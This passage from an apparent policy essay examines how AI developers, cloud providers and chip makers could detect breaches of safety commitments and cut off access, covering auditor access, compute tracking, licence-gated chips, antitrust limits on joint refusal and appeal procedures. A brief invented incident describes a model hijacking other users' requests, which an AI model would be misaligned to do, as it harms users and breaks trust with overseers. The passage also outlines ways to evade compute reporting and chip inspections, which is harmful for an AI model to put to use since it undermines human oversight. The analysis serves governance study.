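The order may have made these plans more popular, and a government that increased its budget after June could have done so partly in response. But demand for computing was rising anyway, so a bigger budget alone wouldn't prove that the order had an effect. The gigafactories would make Europe a larger customer for Nvidia, at least at first. They would protect Europeans if an American cloud company closed their accounts, but not if the American government blocked further shipments of chips.

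Europe asked for guaranteed access when it joined Pax Silica, which suggests that it expects to remain a customer rather than turn to other models or chips.

Examples of actual switching are harder to find than statements about it. The International Criminal Court in The Hague is one from before the order. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and Khan then lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. By the end of October, the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The court had much stronger reasons to leave than most customers, because the United States had singled it out. Office software is also far easier to replace than a frontier model.

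Moonshot's rush of subscribers in July came five weeks after the order and three days after the launch of a very good model. Usage data could separate the effects of the order and the launch. Every customer lost Fable for eighteen days, but only foreigners learned that their nationality was the reason. If foreign companies moved more of their work to open models over the following months than similar American companies did, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much business American developers lost because of the order. Anthropic and the large cloud providers already have most of the billing records needed for that comparison.

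The British government depends on access in a different way, because AISI tests closed models for dangerous abilities and can do so only if their developers let it. It reportedly did not receive some new American models. Open-weight models can't replace them, because AISI's task is to find out what the closed models can do. AISI was still working with its American counterpart in July, when CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, but that model is Chinese, so the assessment doesn't show that AISI had access to the newest American ones. If it didn't, restricting foreign access would also have left fewer independent testers to find dangerous flaws before release.

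## Detecting a breach, carrying out the cut-off and restoring access

Outside testers matter to enforcement because suppliers can detect only some breaches themselves. A developer can search the requests sent to its hosted model, but it can't see whether a tutoring start-up that uses the model checks its pupils' ages, because that happens in the start-up's own app. A cloud provider can see that a developer's chips are running, but not whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

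| Breach | Who sees it directly | What else could reveal it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a hosted model for malware | The developer | Reports from victims | Users disguise requests or spread them over several accounts |
| A deployer leaves out a required safeguard | The deployer | An audit of its product | The deployer can change the product after the audit |
| A developer skips promised safety tests | The developer's staff | Outside evaluators, whistleblowers | Evaluators get little time and information |
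| A company secretly trains a large model on rented chips | The cloud provider, in part | Records from several providers | The company can split the work or use its own chips |
| A state trains a model in secret | The state | Intelligence work, power use, chip tracking | Nobody outside controls the site |

### What auditors get to see

Developers usually decide how much an outside evaluator may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get only "black-box" access: they can send questions and read the answers but can't look inside the model. They also tend to have only days to work. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator working this way may miss a dangerous ability that the model has but doesn't show. The paper describes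 two deeper levels of access. The deepest includes the model's internals and comprehensive information about its training, safeguards and internal tests.

Documents may matter more than the model for enforcing safety commitments. A promise to run a certain test concerns what the staff will do, so an evaluator can check it against the test records.

Giving third-party evaluators deeper access to a model brings security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven, including theft of the model and access that persists after the evaluation. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. But a developer could cite these risks to keep out an evaluator it finds inconvenient, so a commitment is easier to enforce if it specifies in advance what access the evaluator will have.

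### Cloud records, identity checks and chip tracking

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. Researchers have also built classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to hide what they are doing.

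Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate would flag many innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 customers secretly train large models, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both groups. It flags 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Cutting off everyone flagged would be a strong threat, because secret training would raise a customer's risk of losing access from 5 to 95 percent. But the provider would lose 495 honest customers to stop 95 dishonest ones. It would do better to use a flag as a reason to investigate.

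Identity checks, often called know-your-customer checks, establish who owns a customer and what it says it will do with the service. They make it harder for a banned user to return with a second account, but a customer can still avoid detection by splitting its work among providers. For example, if providers must report anyone who uses more than 100 units of computing, a company can buy 30 units from each of four providers without being reported. To catch it, the providers would have to share information and work out that the four customers are the same company.

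Chip sellers can check buyers' identities too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates thorough checks as moderately effective, because software can search company filings for hidden owners. But a check before the sale can't show what the buyer does afterwards.

These methods work least well on a state's own data centres. Infrared images and power use can reveal a large site, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Tracking where chips are can at least show that some have gone missing. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because even light couldn't go any farther and back in that time. The chip therefore can't be in Shanghai, which is more than twice as far away.

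Inspectors can also visit, but owners can fool them. In a 2026 case involving people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run.

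Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could be met, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections. If owners can predict the date, they can move chips beforehand. Nvidia has meanwhile widened its own restrictions on foreign sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

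### Limiting one function, customer or region

After finding a breach, a developer doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and closing the account. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of limit that a developer can place on a hosted model after release:

- on users, by blocking some or by serving only an approved list
- on frequency, such as the number of requests an hour
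- on capabilities, by filtering out malware or turning off fine-tuning
- on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software
- on everything, by shutting the model down

They illustrate the choice with invented incidents. In one, a developer raises the hourly request limit, and users then build agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, a leaked rival model helps attackers get past a developer's filters. The developer considers maintaining access for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. A partial restriction works only if the developer can keep dangerous users from using the access that remains.

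To restrict access by region, a developer can block a country's internet addresses, but users can get round this with a VPN. Verified identity records work better, but the developer must collect them in advance, and Anthropic hadn't verified its users' nationality when the June order came.

### Hospitals and others who depend on the service

O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cost lives. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. When a cut-off comes, the developer should contact these customers first.

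It is harder for a developer to know who a cut-off would affect when a deployer supplies the model to other customers. The developer may know that a software company uses its API but not that forty hospitals use the company's software. The developer's contract could require the company to keep a list of such customers and test the fallback for a cut-off once a year.

Protecting hospitals can also weaken the threat, because a deployer that serves them may conclude that no developer will dare to cut it off, which lowers r. The developer can respond by letting existing hospitals keep access while barring the deployer from adding new ones. This limits the deployer's growth without taking away a service that patients already use.

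Contracts can also lower r. If the developer has promised to keep its service running and must pay for every interruption, it has a reason to overlook a breach or to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for safety incidents and clear terms for refunds.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip maker normally can't take back what it has sold. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run:

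1. When the chip starts, its allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to whoever grants licences.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops working.

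The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and disconnected. Petrie would put thousands of these checks in each chip, each controlling a small but essential part of it, so that a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest. Ten thousand checks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.

Smaller licences cut chips off sooner but leave honest users more exposed to network failures. If a licence lasts a week in normal use and renewals are spread evenly, a chip runs for another three and a half days on average after the authority decides to cut it off. Daily licences would reduce this to half a day, but a two-day network failure would then stop every honest user's chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

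Aarne and Petrie's proposal belongs to a broader family of designs called *flexible hardware guarantees*, which could apply licences more selectively. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring a licence only for certain actions, such as very large training runs, and granting it to developers that pass an audit. A developer that broke the rules could keep running its existing models but not train a bigger one.

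Cloud providers already suspend accounts, but off-switches and remote disablement are still at the research stage, without working prototypes, according to Ansari's April 2026 classification of 20 hardware mechanisms by maturity. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Even if the work started now, it would take until roughly 2032 to 2034 to reach that point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would stay outside the system throughout the transition.

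A firmware update might add licences to existing chips much sooner, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Petrie warns that firmware locks could have a single weak point that a skilled attacker with physical access can exploit. Such locks might therefore restrain a company that wants to keep its warranty and reputation, but probably not a determined state.

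States would also worry about tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 100 such devices it would be under 10 percent, so the test is much more likely to detect a large secret data centre than a small one.

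If several governments must all sign each licence renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, only a bloc can stop them. Ansari thinks many states would reject any arrangement that lets a single party stop the chips.

### Why a supplier hesitates to act alone

A supplier may not want to cut off a customer that breaches its commitment, even if it can detect the breach and cut off only that customer. Suppose developers A and B sell similar models and a deployer uses A's. Access is worth 10 to the deployer, and the best open-weight model is worth 6. Switching to B takes some work and leaves the deployer with 9.5. Complying costs the deployer 1, and, as in the original example, breaking the commitment raises the probability of a cut-off by 0.3. A earns a profit of 2 from the deployer.

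| | A acts alone | A and B both refuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the deployer has after a cut-off | 9.5 | 6 |
| What a cut-off costs it | 0.5 | 4 |
| Threatened loss | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| What the deployer does | Breaks the commitment | Complies |
| A's expected loss of profit | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

If A acts alone, it expects to lose 0.8 and changes nothing, while B gains a customer, so A will be tempted to stop enforcing its rule. If B also refuses to serve the deployer, the deployer complies, and A loses the customer only in the one case in ten where it makes a mistake.

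B has the opposite temptation, because it can profit by taking on the customer that A has turned away. Let h be the probability the deployer assigns to B also refusing. The threatened loss is 0.3 × (0.5 + 3.5h), which exceeds 1 only when h is above about 0.81. The deployer must therefore be fairly sure that B will refuse, and an informal understanding between rivals may not be enough.

A joint refusal also makes mistakes more serious. A deployer that A wrongly cuts off loses 0.5 if it can go to B, and 4 if it can't. If B copies A's list without checking it, B will also refuse the deployers that A cut off by mistake.

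### The antitrust risk of refusing together

In the United States, competitors who agree on whom to serve risk breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. A challenge to such an agreement might resemble the lawsuit that four subscribers to AI services filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The subscribers say this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable.

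The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their complaint that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". In the example, this reasoning would let A cut off the deployer alone, which achieves nothing, and forbid the arrangement that works. A shared list of banned customers would be hard to explain as anything but an agreement, whereas the public statements of support at issue in the lawsuit may not amount to one. But refusing one customer over a specific breach restricts competition much less than slowing a whole industry.

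Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether competitors that slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

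Another expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. The expert thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing harm to competition against other benefits. If so, A and B would have to show that a joint refusal did little harm to competition or even helped it, not just that it made AI safer. The experts weren't asked about cutting off a customer, so their answers are only a guide.

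Uncertainty about antitrust law may be enough to discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial joint testing and information sharing. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 covered only publicly released ones, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says American developers aren't working together to stop distillation, although they would all benefit. Rivals have other reasons not to share information, so the law may explain only part of the lack of cooperation.

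Congress could settle the antitrust question. Lawfare has suggested a safe harbour for safety work, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

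Without an antitrust exemption, an independent auditor could publish its findings, and each developer could decide for itself whether its contract allows a suspension. This is probably legally safer than a shared blacklist, though a court might still find that the developers had an agreement if they adopted identical contract terms together. A law requiring every supplier to refuse would make a private agreement unnecessary, but would raise the worries about government power again.

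### Notice, appeal and a way back

A supplier can reassure its customers by publishing its rules, warning before it acts, increasing the penalty in steps, hearing appeals and saying exactly what will restore access. The EU does most of this when it suspends trade preferences, but the process takes many months, which is too slow for software.

Wardline, a hypothetical company, makes software that summarises patients' notes and drafts prescriptions for forty hospitals. Its contract with the model's developer requires a doctor to approve every prescription. After an update, the software in six hospitals starts sending prescriptions to the pharmacy without approval. The developer can't see this, because the approval button is in Wardline's software. An outside auditor finds the problem during a routine check and reports it.

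| When | What the developer does | What the hospitals keep |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | Stops the model from sending prescriptions for Wardline | Summaries and drafts, while doctors enter prescriptions themselves |
| Day 1 | Sends Wardline the evidence, the rule it broke and a deadline of day 14 | The same |
| Day 15, if the fault remains | Forbids Wardline to add hospitals | The same |
| Day 30 | Ends access for hospitals with a working fallback | Summaries and drafts until day 60 for hospitals without one |
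| Two days after the auditor confirms a repair | Restores full access, with surprise audits for a year | Everything |

Wardline can appeal at any stage to a reviewer who had no part in the decision and must answer within five working days. The later penalties don't take effect until the reviewer answers, but the block on prescriptions stays in place. If the auditor made a mistake, Wardline loses one function for about a week but stays in business.

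Appeals can weaken a threat as well as strengthen it. Suppose they halve f from 0.1 to 0.05, but also let some guilty customers escape, so that r falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In the original example, the threatened loss is then (0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05) × 4 = 1.2, the same as without appeals, but half as many honest customers lose access by mistake. If appeals let off more guilty customers than this, the threat would be weaker than with no appeals at all.

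### When harm is imminent

Warning a user before cutting off access can be dangerous. A ransomware writer given thirty days' notice has thirty more days to attack people, open new accounts and work out how the breach was detected. When the aim is to take away a user's ability to do harm, the supplier should therefore cut off access first and explain afterwards.

Someone must have the authority to cut off access. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented incidents, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic rule suspends most access when more than 3 percent of answers are unsatisfactory. Four hours later, with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down completely, as the company's plan allows.

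A supplier could abuse its power to block access without notice by calling every breach an emergency. One safeguard is to limit an emergency block to the function involved and end it after, say, 72 hours unless an independent reviewer confirms it. The supplier also needs a test for when to act without notice. Let p be the chance that the suspected breach is real, H the harm from waiting if it is, and L the harm from blocking an innocent customer. Acting at once is better when p·H > (1 − p)·L, or p > L/(L + H). If waiting could do 100 times as much harm as a mistaken block, a 1 percent chance of a breach is enough. If it could do only twice as much, the chance should be above one-third. A narrow block lowers L, so the supplier can justify it on weaker evidence than it would need to close the whole account.
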